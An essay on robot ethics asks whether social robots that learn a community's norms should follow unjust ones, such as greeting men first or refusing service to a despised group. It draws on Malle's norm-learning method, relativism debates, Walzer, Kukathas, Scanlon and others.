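# Unjust local norms and the limits of a robot's deference to communities

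## How a robot comes to follow a community's norms

Social robots work directly with people, for example by greeting visitors, fetching medication, guiding patients or keeping care home residents company. Many of the rules they need to follow are unwritten. Whom to greet first, how close to stand and when to keep quiet differ between workplaces, so many researchers want robots to learn the local rules by asking people or watching them. Most of these rules are harmless, but some are discriminatory or dangerous, and a robot that learns well will learn those too. People who study robot ethics disagree about whether the robot should then follow the community anyway, keep to ethical limits that hold regardless of the local rule, or work against the rule.

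### What a social norm is

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a social norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group prefer to follow on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough others in the group follow the rule in situations of this type. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it too, and may punish them if they do not. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) uses coffee to illustrate the difference between a norm and a widespread preference. Joining the queue to order is a norm, but taking milk is only a preference, because the many people who do so do not demand it of each other.

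Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define norms by attitudes instead, in a 2013 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. For them, a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of the members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know that the others do. Bicchieri's conditions concern what people believe about each other, so a norm can survive in a group where hardly anyone approves of it. Under the 2013 definition, a rule without real support is not a norm, however many people obey it.

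Neither definition requires a norm to be good. The encyclopedia describes discriminatory norms against women and minorities as a persistent problem for theories that explain norms by their usefulness, and cites experiments in which peer punishment kept inefficient norms in place. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work to argue that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. A norm is unjust if it wrongs some of the people it governs, for example by treating them as inferior or exposing them to harm, however many people endorse it. Endorsing a norm here means personally approving of it, as distinct from following it or knowing that others expect it.

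A survey can measure what people do, what they think others expect, or what they themselves approve of, and these can differ. In a 1972 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord in the sample was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others support it. Behaviour can also differ from attitudes. In 1934 Richard LaPiere reported tolerant behaviour towards Chinese people in the United States at a time when anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread. A 1969 study found that whether people discriminated depended mainly on what they believed society wanted of them, rather than on what they personally thought right.

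When a robot asks members of a community how to behave in a given setting, the answer it gets is a reported norm. Unless the question is worded very carefully, it will be unclear exactly what they were reporting.

### Teaching norms to a robot

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, has worked with several co-authors on one of the more explicit procedures for teaching a machine a community's norms. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil argued in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (2015) that, to be fit as social partners, robots must be able to learn norms flexibly, activate them according to context and update them continuously. Malle, Rosen and colleagues turned this idea into a sequence of stages in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020).

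The designers first decide which community the robot will serve and in what role, then find out that community's norms for each setting the robot will enter. Malle and colleagues tried this with 80 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each participant saw four pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach or a boardroom, and had up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other condition, "not allowed to do here". Two research assistants merged answers that meant the same thing. Each norm's consensus score was the share of participants who had written it down.

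Norms were very local. Of the 80 leading prescriptions (ten for each of eight scenes), 70 appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 leading prohibitions. In a follow-up, 100 people judged ready-made candidate norms by pressing a yes or no key. They almost unanimously recognised the prescriptions that belonged to a scene but were less sure about prohibitions. Malle and colleagues add that, for a real deployment, designers would also consult manuals and training materials and interview the people concerned.

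The results go into a Starting Norm Base. Formally, each norm is a tuple:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

In community S and context C, action A has a deontic force D_f and a prevalence P. Deontic force is how strongly members demand the action of each other. One version of the scale runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. Prevalence is how far the community actually obeys the norm. A nursing robot might store "in a patient's room, be quiet" and, for a narrower context, "in a patient's room, when the patient asks a question, answer it".

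The robot looks for a plan that reaches its goal while violating norms as little as possible, and it counts breaking a strong norm as worse than breaking a weak one. It also treats efficiency as a norm, with a suggested force of 0.3. The robot may therefore break a moderate prohibition to follow a strong prescription. Malle and colleagues give the example of lying to save a life. Designers can have the robot consult a supervisor before it makes some of these trade-offs.

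The community then corrects the system through what Malle and colleagues call the Norm-Learning Game. The system proposes a plan for a task, such as taking medication to a patient's room, and human teachers from the community where the robot will work comment on it. They can point out that the system has mistaken the context, left out a norm or given a norm the wrong weight. Their feedback produces a Refined Norm Base. More rounds follow in virtual reality. Once the robot obeys the norms reliably and people trust it, it starts work in the real building, where the updating continues.

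### Where an unjust norm gets in

Suppose local norms include ranking people by sex or turning some of them away. Such a rule enters when participants list what one is supposed to do, and the more of them mention it, the higher its consensus score. It then joins the norm base like any other norm. The tuple records how strongly people demand an action and how widely they comply, but not whom the norm harms or which members reported it. Correction can then make things worse, because if the robot's plan omits the discriminatory step, a conscientious teacher will see a missing norm and add it.

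A competing norm, such as "treat all visitors with equal respect", might outweigh the unjust one, but its force would come from the same community. A more promising check is Malle and colleagues' proposal that the robot compare the feedback of all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification, which may lead people to reflect on biases in their own norms. This works only if the teachers then change their minds, and a community that is consistent in its prejudice gives the robot few inconsistencies to point out.

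The hybrid approach that Malle and colleagues recommend in their 2019 paper could provide a stronger safeguard. Designers supply some legal, moral and social norms in advance, and the robot learns and updates the rest. The robot has some protection if one of the supplied norms forbids discrimination and later teaching cannot erode it. A moral axiom, a premise that no testimony can overturn, would have this property. But this protection comes from the designers' choice of norms rather than from learning from the community. Malle and colleagues also consider teachers who set out to corrupt a robot, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and they trust human communities to make up for the failings of some teachers. That seems a reasonable defence against a few vandals, but it doesn't help when the majority holds the unjust norm, because the majority does most of the teaching.

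As of 2020, the model had not been fully tested. The closest recent measurements concern AI agents in simulated communities rather than physical robots. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed an agent as a newcomer in a small grid-world café, shop or post office and gave it 200 steps to work out a hidden rule from what others did and from red crosses that marked violations. The agent then had to finish new tasks without breaking the rule once. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, managed this in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. At least in this setting, telling an agent the rule works much better than leaving it to learn by watching, so what people say when asked about their norms matters a good deal.

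The rules in these tests are deliberately arbitrary, so that no model can have learned them beforehand. Some assign doors or seats by social group, which the agents display as shirt colours, and the scoring treats compliance with these rules the same as compliance with a rule about queueing. This is reasonable as a measure of learning, since the groups mean nothing, but it means that a model can get a perfect score only if it follows the segregation rules perfectly too.

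Wynn and colleagues found a different weakness in language-model agents that had to learn a group's rule to gain access to its discussion. The agents copied members' idiosyncratic habits along with the rule the group enforced, even when the experimenters penalised the copying. A robot with that fault could adopt a few people's rudeness as its policy, even if the community had no such norm.

### The reception robot

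In a hypothetical case, the designers of a reception robot for an office building ask 100 occupants, 70 men and 30 women, how it should behave. Eighty of them say that when a man and a woman arrive together, the robot should address the man first.

| Occupants | "Address the man first" | Any other answer | Share saying "man first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 men | 66 | 4 | 94% |
| 30 women | 14 | 16 | 47% |
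| All 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The 80% is much too high to come from a few people with unusual views, and many occupants would probably think a robot that turned to the woman first had made a mistake. A robot built for deference lets the community's reported norms determine what it does, so it will address the man.

But the figure averages over two groups that disagree. Nearly all the men gave this answer, but fewer than half of the women, whom the rule puts second, did. The figure also depends on the ratio of men to women in the workplace. With 30 men and 70 women answering at the same rates, it would have been about 61%.

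The eighty may also have been reporting different things. Some of the 14 women and 66 men may think it right that the man comes first, while others may have answered that way because they know people in the building expect it. Nobody has checked what the occupants do when a couple walks in, so the 80% is not the prevalence P in the formula above. Nor has anyone asked how much they would mind if the robot did something else. The other 20 might want the woman first, or whoever is nearer, or no rule. The designers also did not survey visitors, with whom a receptionist spends much of the day.

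A single greeting makes a woman wait only a second or two. But a robot that does this with every mixed pair, all day, treats women as the lesser party as a matter of policy, which is a reason to call the norm unjust even though each instance is small. Because people will weigh this differently, it helps to compare the norm with a lighter and a heavier case, each with the same 80 out of 100 in favour.

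In the mild variant, the norm is that the robot should greet the older of two visitors first. This custom also ranks people, but most of them will at some point be the older visitor, and it doesn't seem to mark anyone as inferior.

In the grave variant, the occupants say that the robot should refuse service to members of a group they despise. They want it not to give these visitors directions or a badge, or call the person they came to see. Many countries have laws that would settle this case, so suppose that local law doesn't cover it. A survey may do even worse here than in the original case, because a building whose occupants despise a group may well have no occupants from that group. The robot could then find 100% support for the norm without having surveyed anyone the norm harms.

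### Three kinds of relativism

Someone who replies that this is just how they do things in that building, and that outsiders have no right to object, conflates three claims that philosophers distinguish.

Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that communities differ, perhaps deeply, in what they hold to be right. Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a community's standards, so that "the man should come first" could be true in one building and false in the next. Normative relativism holds that one ought to tolerate or follow the standards of other communities. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, gives a version on which it is wrong to judge or interfere with the practices of people whose morality differs from one's own. Following a practice goes further than tolerating it. A robot that turns away the despised visitor is taking part in the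 practice, and it could decline to do so without interfering with anyone else's conduct.

The descriptive claim does not entail the metaethical one. Two communities may disagree because one of them is wrong about the facts, or because a value they share requires different conduct in different circumstances. Argument might resolve even a disagreement about basic values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), philosophers generally agree that metaethical relativism would not directly follow even if the descriptive claim were true without qualification.

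The descriptive claim that people disagree about morality does not entail any normative claim about how to treat those who disagree with us. Adding metaethical relativism does not obviously help, because if moral truth varies from society to society, then "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in some societies and false in others. Wong has tried to fill this gap with the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that is already an ethical principle of tolerance, and Wong took it from Kant, who was not a relativist. People who reject relativism can also be tolerant, since thinking a society is wrong about something does not commit anyone to interfering with it.

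The survey gives the reception robot, at best, rough descriptive evidence. Critics of descriptive relativism complain that anthropologists have treated cultures as uniform when they usually contain many dissenting voices. The claim "this building holds that men come first" has the same defect, because 16 of the building's 30 women did not say so. Even if all 100 had agreed, their agreement would not show what the robot should do without a further premise explaining why the occupants' view should decide the matter.

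## The case for following what the community endorses

An argument from "most people here say so" to "the robot should do so" needs a premise about why the occupants' view should decide the matter. Defenders of deference have offered several, often without distinguishing them. Some think that no moral standard stands above the community's own, in which case the occupants can hardly be wrong about what is right in their building. Others allow that there may be a higher standard but think outsiders know too little about the community to apply it, though outsiders can learn more. Still others think outsiders have no standing to overrule a community even when they are right, and then a lot depends on who is interfering with whom.

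### Deference in robotics

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued in *Moral Machines* (2008), an early and widely cited book on machine ethics, that robots with social tasks need some ability to learn the norms of the place where they work. They did not advocate pure deference. Designers can build ethics into a machine from the top down, by programming in principles, or from the bottom up, by letting it learn roughly as children do. Wallach notes in *Yale Scientific* that both approaches have weaknesses.

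Bertram Malle puts the case more strongly in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). People often ask whose norms a robot should learn, and Malle answers "obviously, the norms of its community", just as for a newborn. A robot also has a narrower job than a child, so one that looks after elderly people needs to know how to behave in a care home but not in a kindergarten.

The comparison with newborns explains where a robot's norms will come from, but not whether the robot should follow them. A child who grew up in the office building would learn that the man comes first, but few people would think this settles how that person should behave at thirty.

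In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz also judge it impossible to program the vast network of human norms in advance. Scheutz and Malle (2017) add in *Moral Robots* that philosophers still disagree about which ethical theory is correct, so anyone who builds one in has to pick a side. These are good reasons for a robot to learn most norms locally, but weaker reasons for it to learn all of them that way. Designers can still write a rule against turning people away for their ethnicity, even if they can't write down thousands of rules of etiquette. Philosophers who disagree about theory also often agree about cases, and it would be hard to find a Kantian or a utilitarian today who defends the receptionist that refuses service to a despised group.

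Malle seems to accept this. His op-ed *How to raise a moral robot* (Hot Air, 2015) proposes "democratic robot learning", in which programmers hard-code a few fundamental norms, including prevention of harm, politeness and respect, and the robot learns the rest from the community. But the robot also learns from the community what politeness means in a given setting, and many of the eighty occupants would presumably say that it means addressing the man first.

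A related difficulty is deciding who should teach the robot. Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn from the feedback of "trustworthy community representatives". If the designers choose these representatives, they apply their own view of whose opinion counts. A more consistent believer in deference would ask the community whom it regards as its legitimate teachers. That works well in a hospital ward where everyone trusts the same senior nurse. In the office building, 70 men and 30 women would choose the teachers, so the men could outvote the women on that choice too.

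Rolf, Crook and Steil go furthest in *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018), which proposes to base robot ethics strictly on what behaviour seems socially acceptable and to give up on ideal ethical standards. They point out that much of the debate concerns dilemmas on which humans cannot agree, and they take this as a sign that people have been asking the wrong questions. In their view, a robot should develop acceptable behaviour through social rewards.

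Two of them, Rolf and Crook, had already given a fuller argument in *What if*, which discusses robots that form goals their designers never foresaw. Suppose an owner asks a household robot to fetch cash from a bank machine. At home the robot is allowed to pick up any object its owner wants, so it may have no concept of property and might steal the money if it cannot withdraw it. Designers cannot write a rule for every such surprise. Simple rules also work badly when every option does some harm, and the longer the list of rules gets, the harder it is to keep consistent. Rolf and Crook also worry that built-in ethics may reflect the designers' preferences more than those of the people the robot affects.

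The proposed alternative is a robot that assigns values to possible future situations. Some of the value comes from self-regarding motives, such as keeping itself running, and some from social motives, such as empathy, obedience and the need for acceptance. The robot learns the social part from how people react to it. Before adopting a goal from an instruction, it checks the goal against these values, so obedience is only one of several considerations.

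Rolf and Crook acknowledge that a robot that learns its ethics socially will be open to the same failings as people. They cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. The Stanford study is weaker evidence, since later archival research showed that the experimenters had coached the guards. Rolf and Crook think we may have to face such flaws as long as nobody has universal and verifiably comprehensive rules of ethics. But a short list of prohibitions could prevent some serious wrongs without being comprehensive.

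The source of the feedback is also a problem. The robot in this design avoids behaviour that would drive away its important social partners. A robot receptionist that turns away a despised group will please the occupants it sees every day, while the visitors it offends leave and have little chance to teach it anything. But social acceptability need not mean acceptability to the occupants. Rolf, Crook and Steil were writing partly in response to public outcry over the behaviour of adaptive machines, and a wider public might be outraged by a robot that the occupants like. On this broader reading, their programme could favour overriding the local norm.

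### If no standard stands above the community's

Gilbert Harman gave one of the best-known philosophical arguments for relativism in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). It concerns what Harman calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone morally ought to do something. In outline:

1. To say that a person morally ought to do something implies that they have reasons to do it, and that the speaker endorses those reasons.
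2. Moral reasons of this kind come from an implicit agreement, in which each person intends to act in certain ways on the understanding that others intend to do the same.
3. Different groups have reached different agreements, and none includes everyone.
4. So what a person morally ought to do is always relative to some agreement.

Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the members of the organisation and despising everyone else. His next job is to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man morally ought not to do it, because he is not moved by the moral considerations that move other people. Other people can still regard him as a criminal and an enemy, and send the police after him. So Harman's relativism does not require anyone to leave people with different moralities alone.

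The argument also may not favour the occupants. The robot has made no agreement with anyone, but its designers have. If their agreement forbids discrimination, then on Harman's account it gives them a reason not to build a robot that discriminates. The argument would support deference only if designers took on the moral agreement of whichever community they sell to, and Harman's argument gives no reason to think they do.

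David Wong defends a more restrained relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006):

1. Moralities are human creations that serve certain purposes, chiefly making cooperation possible and guiding people towards worthwhile lives.
2. These purposes, together with facts about human nature, rule out many possible moralities but leave more than one.
3. Nothing further could show that one of the remaining moralities is the single true one.
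4. So there is more than one true morality.

For example, a morality centred on individual rights and one centred on relationships and community might both pass, though they would often conflict over what to do.

Bernard Williams attacked the step from relativism to tolerance in *Morality* (1972). He considers a relativist who says that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and concludes that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. The American Anthropological Association came close to combining these claims in its 1947 statement on human rights. Williams points out that the claims are inconsistent, because the conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that holds for every society, which the premise rules out.

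A relativist can answer that the duty of tolerance belongs to particular moralities, including the liberal one that many robot designers probably hold. This answer is consistent, but it gives the occupants much less than they wanted. If the designers tolerate other communities because of their own values, those values also set the limits of that tolerance, and liberal limits usually fall well short of allowing a ban on serving a despised minority.

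Wong can say more, because his relativism does not accept every morality. He thinks any adequate morality needs norms of reciprocity and cannot rely on falsehoods to justify subordinating some people to others. If the occupants put men first because they believe women are less rational, their norm fails this test. Greeting older people first, out of gratitude for what they have done, seems to pass. The despised visitors are a harder case, since a morality could serve cooperation among the occupants while treating outsiders with contempt. Wong's constraints protect the visitors only if the occupants must be able to justify the norm to everyone it governs, not just to each other.

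Relativists also need to say which group's standards count. In the norm-teaching method, Malle and colleagues treat every norm as relative to a community S, which the designers define before they measure anything. For the reception robot, S could be the occupants, the firm that pays for the robot, everyone who uses the lobby, or the city. Among the occupants, 80 out of 100 want the robot to greet the man first. Suppose the designers also ask 300 visitors, and 120 of them agree. Support falls to 200 out of 400, or 50%. The designers can't use the occupants' norms to decide whether to count the visitors, because whether to go by those norms is what is in dispute. Harman could reply that people are party to many agreements at once, and that an act may be right relative to one and wrong relative to another. That may well be true, but the designers still have to decide whom the robot greets first.

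Williams noticed a similar difficulty in the claim that a society needs its values to survive. If its values are part of what makes it that society, the claim is trivially true, because with other values it would be a different society. If a society is just its people, the claim is often false, as with the office, which would easily survive a change in its greetings.

### Walzer and shared understandings

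Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) is about how social goods should be distributed. Walzer counts honour and recognition among these goods, along with money, office and medical care, so his argument also applies to who gets greeted first.

1. Goods get their meaning from the people who make and share them. Bread can be the staff of life, the body of Christ or a means of hospitality.
2. What counts as a just distribution of a good depends on what it means to those people.
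3. These meanings differ between societies.
4. So a society is just when its members live by their shared understandings, and overriding those understandings is unjust.

Walzer applies this to caste. The members of an Indian village divide the harvest from a common heap without bargaining. Everyone has a claim to some grain, but the shares are unequal and follow the caste hierarchy. Walzer thinks this division is just among the villagers if they really accept the doctrines behind caste. A visitor may try to persuade them that the doctrines are false, but may not impose a different division in the name of justice.

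Walzer supplements his relativism with a standard that applies to every community, and so avoids Williams's objection. He thinks that people everywhere are equal as makers of culture, and that treating them justly means respecting what they have made. But this raises the question of how much the lowest castes contributed to the understanding that governs them. Susan Moller Okin pressed this point in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). She argued that in a society with deep and lasting domination, the powerful do much to shape what everyone else believes, so apparent agreement may itself result from the injustice. Ronald Dworkin objected in *To Each His Own* (1983), a review of Walzer's book, that people argue about justice where they have no shared understanding, so a theory that relies on one has little to offer them when they need it most.

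Walzer held that when people openly disagree, a just society should be faithful to the disagreement and give it channels for expression. Sixteen of the 30 women did not say that the man should come first, so the 80% figure shows a majority but hardly a shared understanding. A follower of Walzer should therefore hesitate to let the reception robot act as if there were one. If all 100 occupants had agreed, that follower would have to accept the norm or side with Okin about how the agreement came about.

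### What outsiders do not know

Walzer also states the argument from ignorance well. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), he defends a strong presumption against intervening in other countries, partly because foreigners know too little of the history, loyalties and resentments that connect a people to its government. He drops the presumption for extreme cases such as massacre and enslavement, which outsiders can recognize without much local knowledge.

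The same reasoning is plausible for robots. A designer in another city may not know whether greeting the older visitor first expresses respect, habit or a private joke. This reasoning also fits Rolf and Crook's practical worries better than relativism does. They mostly doubt that designers can anticipate local circumstances, and someone who believes in universal moral truths can share that doubt.

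How much deference ignorance supports depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a norm is unjust, H the harm of following it if it is, and D the harm of overriding it if it is not, through offence and lost trust. Following the norm does less expected harm when pH < (1 − p)D, that is, when

p < D / (D + H)

If H is half of D for "greet the older visitor first", the robot should follow the norm unless its designers are more than two-thirds sure that it is unjust. If H is 20 times D for "refuse service to the despised group", a probability of about 5% that the norm is unjust is enough to make following it the worse choice, and it is hard to see how anyone could put the probability lower than that. These numbers are invented, and some people would object to weighing discrimination against offence at all, but they would presumably want the robot to defer even less in the second case.

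The occupants know more than the designers about how greetings work in their building, but they may know very little about the people they refuse to serve, or about what it is like to be left standing in a lobby without a badge. The visitors understand that experience better than the occupants do.

### Standing and the right to leave

Someone can be right about an injustice and still have no business correcting it. Most people think this about how their neighbours divide the housework, for example. Chandran Kukathas builds a political theory on a related thought in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003):

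1. People disagree deeply about how to live and about justice itself, and it is a serious wrong to force them to act against their consciences.
2. No authority, including the state, is entitled to settle these disagreements for everyone.
3. People who are free to leave a group, and stay, acquiesce in its authority.
4. So outsiders should tolerate the group's practices, even illiberal ones, provided that members may leave.

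Kukathas, who is not a relativist, accepts that some of the groups he would tolerate will treat their members badly. But he thinks it is more dangerous to have a central power correct them, because that power may be unjust too and its mistakes will affect everyone.

An obvious objection is that some people cannot leave. Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that girls in many patriarchal groups get less schooling, marry early and learn to see themselves in ways that make leaving almost unthinkable. Kukathas replies that people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by doing so. But in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he wrote that a substantive freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to those who do. Women in the office building can look for other jobs, but if the same supplier has trained its robots on similar surveys all over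 the city, the women will find robot receptionists that behave the same way in other buildings.

The right to leave doesn't help the despised visitors, because they are trying to get in. Kukathas's view may even count against them, because freedom of association includes the freedom to keep people out, which a private club could appeal to. Exclusion is harder to defend this way in an office building, where the occupant expecting the visitor also has freedom of association. When the robot refuses to call that occupant, it enforces the majority's preference against them.

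The larger problem with appealing to standing is that it restricts only interference, and a designer who leaves a discriminatory function out of a robot may not be interfering with anyone. A printer who declines to make a sign barring an ethnic group from the lobby has not overruled the building's occupants, who remain free to turn people away themselves. The occupants have a better complaint if designers remotely change the behaviour of a robot they already own, or if the robot starts reporting or lecturing them in their own lobby.

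### Mild norms and grave ones

Deference works well for mild norms. If people in the building expect the robot to greet the older visitor first, it should do so. They know better than the designers what the greeting means, a mistake would do little harm, and it is reasonable to let people arrange their own courtesies. This argument does not depend on relativism, so someone who believes in universal moral truths can accept it.

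In the case of the refusal of service, none of the three grounds gives the robot a reason to comply. Even if relativism is true, it does not require the designers to replace their own standards with the occupants'. Ignorance would have to be extraordinarily deep to leave real doubt about whether the norm is unjust. Standing still matters, but only as a limit on what designers may do to the occupants. It may well forbid them to punish the occupants or use the robot to police the building, but it would not oblige the robot to turn the visitor away.

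The original norm, "address the man first", lies between these cases. The designers might not know what the greeting means to people in the building, but they can find out by asking the women, more than half of whom have already declined to support it. The men also can't easily tell the designers to stay out of the community's affairs when part of the community disagrees with them. The case for deference is therefore weak, although each greeting does so little harm that some people would still follow the majority to avoid conflict.

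## The case for ethical limits that override local norms

Every argument for deference assumes that a community's norms are at least a good first guess at how a robot should behave. Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert (2023) dispute this in *The Seven Troubles with Norm-Compliant Robots*. They argue that people follow norms because others expect them to, often without thinking and sometimes against their own convictions, so someone who follows a norm has not necessarily acted well. In their view, robotics researchers tend to mistake norms for a record of good behaviour.

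Many people still assume that robots should follow social norms. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026) argues that robots should pursue their goals in this way, for example by letting passengers out of a lift before going in. Few people would object to that norm, or to most others a robot will meet. But *Who is responsible?* (2025), which discusses robots, gender and blame, warns that people easily mistake social norms for moral ones, and that robots may help to perpetuate harmful social norms.

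Coggins and Steinert describe seven troubles:

- Norm biases: designers favour the norms of their own group. A reception robot that asks visitors to uncover their faces, as many western European workplaces do, may offend Muslim women who wear a veil.
- Paternalism: a panel that picks the robot's norms may impose them on people who have every right to ignore them.
- Tyranny of the majority: if the users vote instead, the larger group can impose its norms on the smaller.
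- Pluralistic ignorance: people may report a norm that most of them privately reject.
- Paths of least resistance: people go on following norms they have given up believing in, because changing a habit takes effort.
- Outdated norms: communities drop norms without warning, as many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks in 2020, and a robot may lag behind.
- Robot-induced norm change: people adapt to the robot and may lose practices they valued, such as care by other people.

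### What majorities have endorsed

Coggins and Steinert argue that letting users choose a robot's norms, through surveys, feedback or programming it themselves, has the same problem as elections. It seems less paternalistic than leaving the choice to a panel, but as Alexis de Tocqueville wrote of democracy in *Democracy in America* (1835), a majority can get what it wants and disregard everyone else unless some institution protects them. If 51% of users want a norm and 49% don't, almost half the people who helped to program the robot will think it behaves badly.

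Designers could require that an overwhelming majority support a norm, but this may favour norms that are popular only because nobody questions them any more. John Stuart Mill called such beliefs dead dogmas. Coggins and Steinert suggest the handshake as a mild example, since it spreads germs and obliges people who dislike physical contact to touch strangers.

Coggins and Steinert's serious examples are racial segregation and the denial of the vote to women. White Americans generally endorsed segregation for much of the country's history, and until the early twentieth century people in supposedly democratic countries typically thought women unfit for politics. Coggins and Steinert think majorities would probably have voted to keep both. In Switzerland, the all-male electorate rejected votes for women in national elections by 67% in 1959. A survey of voters that year would have found the same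 support for the norm, but it would have left out the women the norm excluded. The electorate accepted votes for women in national elections only in 1971. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the men voted no again in 1990, and the Federal Supreme Court overruled them later that year.

A norm's popularity can still be evidence in its favor, and Coggins and Steinert want research on norm-following robots to continue. But designers can't tell from their argument which popular norms to reject. Hardly anyone now defends segregation, but judging a norm that people still defend requires a standard. Coggins and Steinert mainly refer readers to other works, such as John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, for principles that protect minorities.

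### Acceptance and acceptability

The philosopher Behnam Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, distinguishes social acceptance, which means that a community accepts or merely tolerates a new technology, from ethical acceptability, which depends on reflection about the moral issues the technology raises. Surveys tend to conflate the two.

Taebi gives the example of a company that asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". The communities nominated sites, but the company had not told them that the plant would enrich uranium, and it had left out the people who lived closest to the proposed sites. Acceptance can also rest on morally bad reasons or an unfair procedure. Both problems arise in the grave variant of the reception robot case, where the occupants want the robot to refuse service to a group out of contempt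 and nobody asked the visitors.

Taebi writes about nuclear waste and other risky technologies, but the distinction also applies to robots. Rolf, Crook and Steil want to base robot ethics on what seems socially acceptable, which is what Taebi calls acceptance. *From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design?* uses the distinction to criticise design methods that build in whatever users value, on the grounds that considering people's values is necessary for ethical design but not sufficient. It recommends designing around norms instead, partly because they predict behaviour better across cultures, but a norm that predicts behaviour well can still be unjust.

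Taebi doesn't think that ethicists should decide alone, either. Their analyses usually leave out the opinions of the people affected, who have a right to be heard and often know things that outsiders don't. Taebi proposes combining ethical analysis with these opinions through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from Rawls that involves moving back and forth between judgments about particular cases, general principles and moral theories, and revising each until they fit together. The occupants' views could lead the designers to revise a principle, but 80 votes out of 100 would not settle the matter.

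### Justifying a norm to those who bear its cost

Counting how many people support a norm doesn't show how much it harms those who lose by it, or how it could be justified to them. It also mixes different kinds of preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences about one's own welfare from preferences about what would be good overall, and warns that the sum of people's reported preferences may not track either welfare or goodness. An occupant who wants the robot to turn someone away is mainly expressing a preference about how another person should fare. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting such preferences fails to treat people as equals, because what each person gets then depends partly on how much others like them.

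*Justice After Identity* (2026), which is about language models, concludes that preferences are evidence about how an AI should behave but not the final standard. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a possible standard. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. To test a principle, one compares each person's complaint against it with the complaints individuals would have against the alternatives, without adding up different people's complaints.

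In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. The station can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

The same reasoning protects the despised visitor. Suppose that serving the visitor would cause each of the 100 occupants one unit of annoyance, while turning the visitor away would cause that person 50 units of harm. Then:

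- A headcount favours refusal by 100 to 1.
- Total harm also favours refusal, since serving the visitor costs 100 units and refusing costs 50.
- Comparing individuals favours service, because the visitor's complaint of 50 is much larger than any occupant's complaint of 1.

Scanlon doesn't put numbers on complaints, and would probably give this annoyance no weight at all, since it comes from contempt.

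"Address the man first" also does badly on this test. A man loses almost nothing if the robot sometimes addresses someone else first, but a woman whom it always addresses second has a complaint about her standing in the building. Greeting the older visitor first is easier to defend to the younger one, who will probably grow old and be greeted first too.

Scanlon's test requires that a norm be justifiable to everyone, but it doesn't let any one person block a norm, because a complaint counts as reasonable only after comparison with other people's complaints. It therefore avoids a problem that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted by Taebi, sees in informed consent, which gives each individual a veto and so would be unrealistic for engineering projects. A harder problem is that numbers seem to matter when harms are of similar size, since it would be odd to be indifferent between saving one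 person and saving five. Many philosophers therefore let numbers count among comparable complaints, but this would not help the occupants, because annoyance isn't comparable to exclusion.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue that the usual aims for AI, such as following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, neglect the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect. They want AI to follow principles that result from fair processes. A survey that leaves out the visitors would not be a fair process for deciding how to treat them.

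### Nussbaum's argument from capabilities

Sometimes the people a norm harms endorse it, as some of the 14 women who answered "man first" may do. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes an Indian woman called Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work. Jayamma did not complain, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently not thought of themselves as malnourished. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have adjusted them to poor or unjust conditions.

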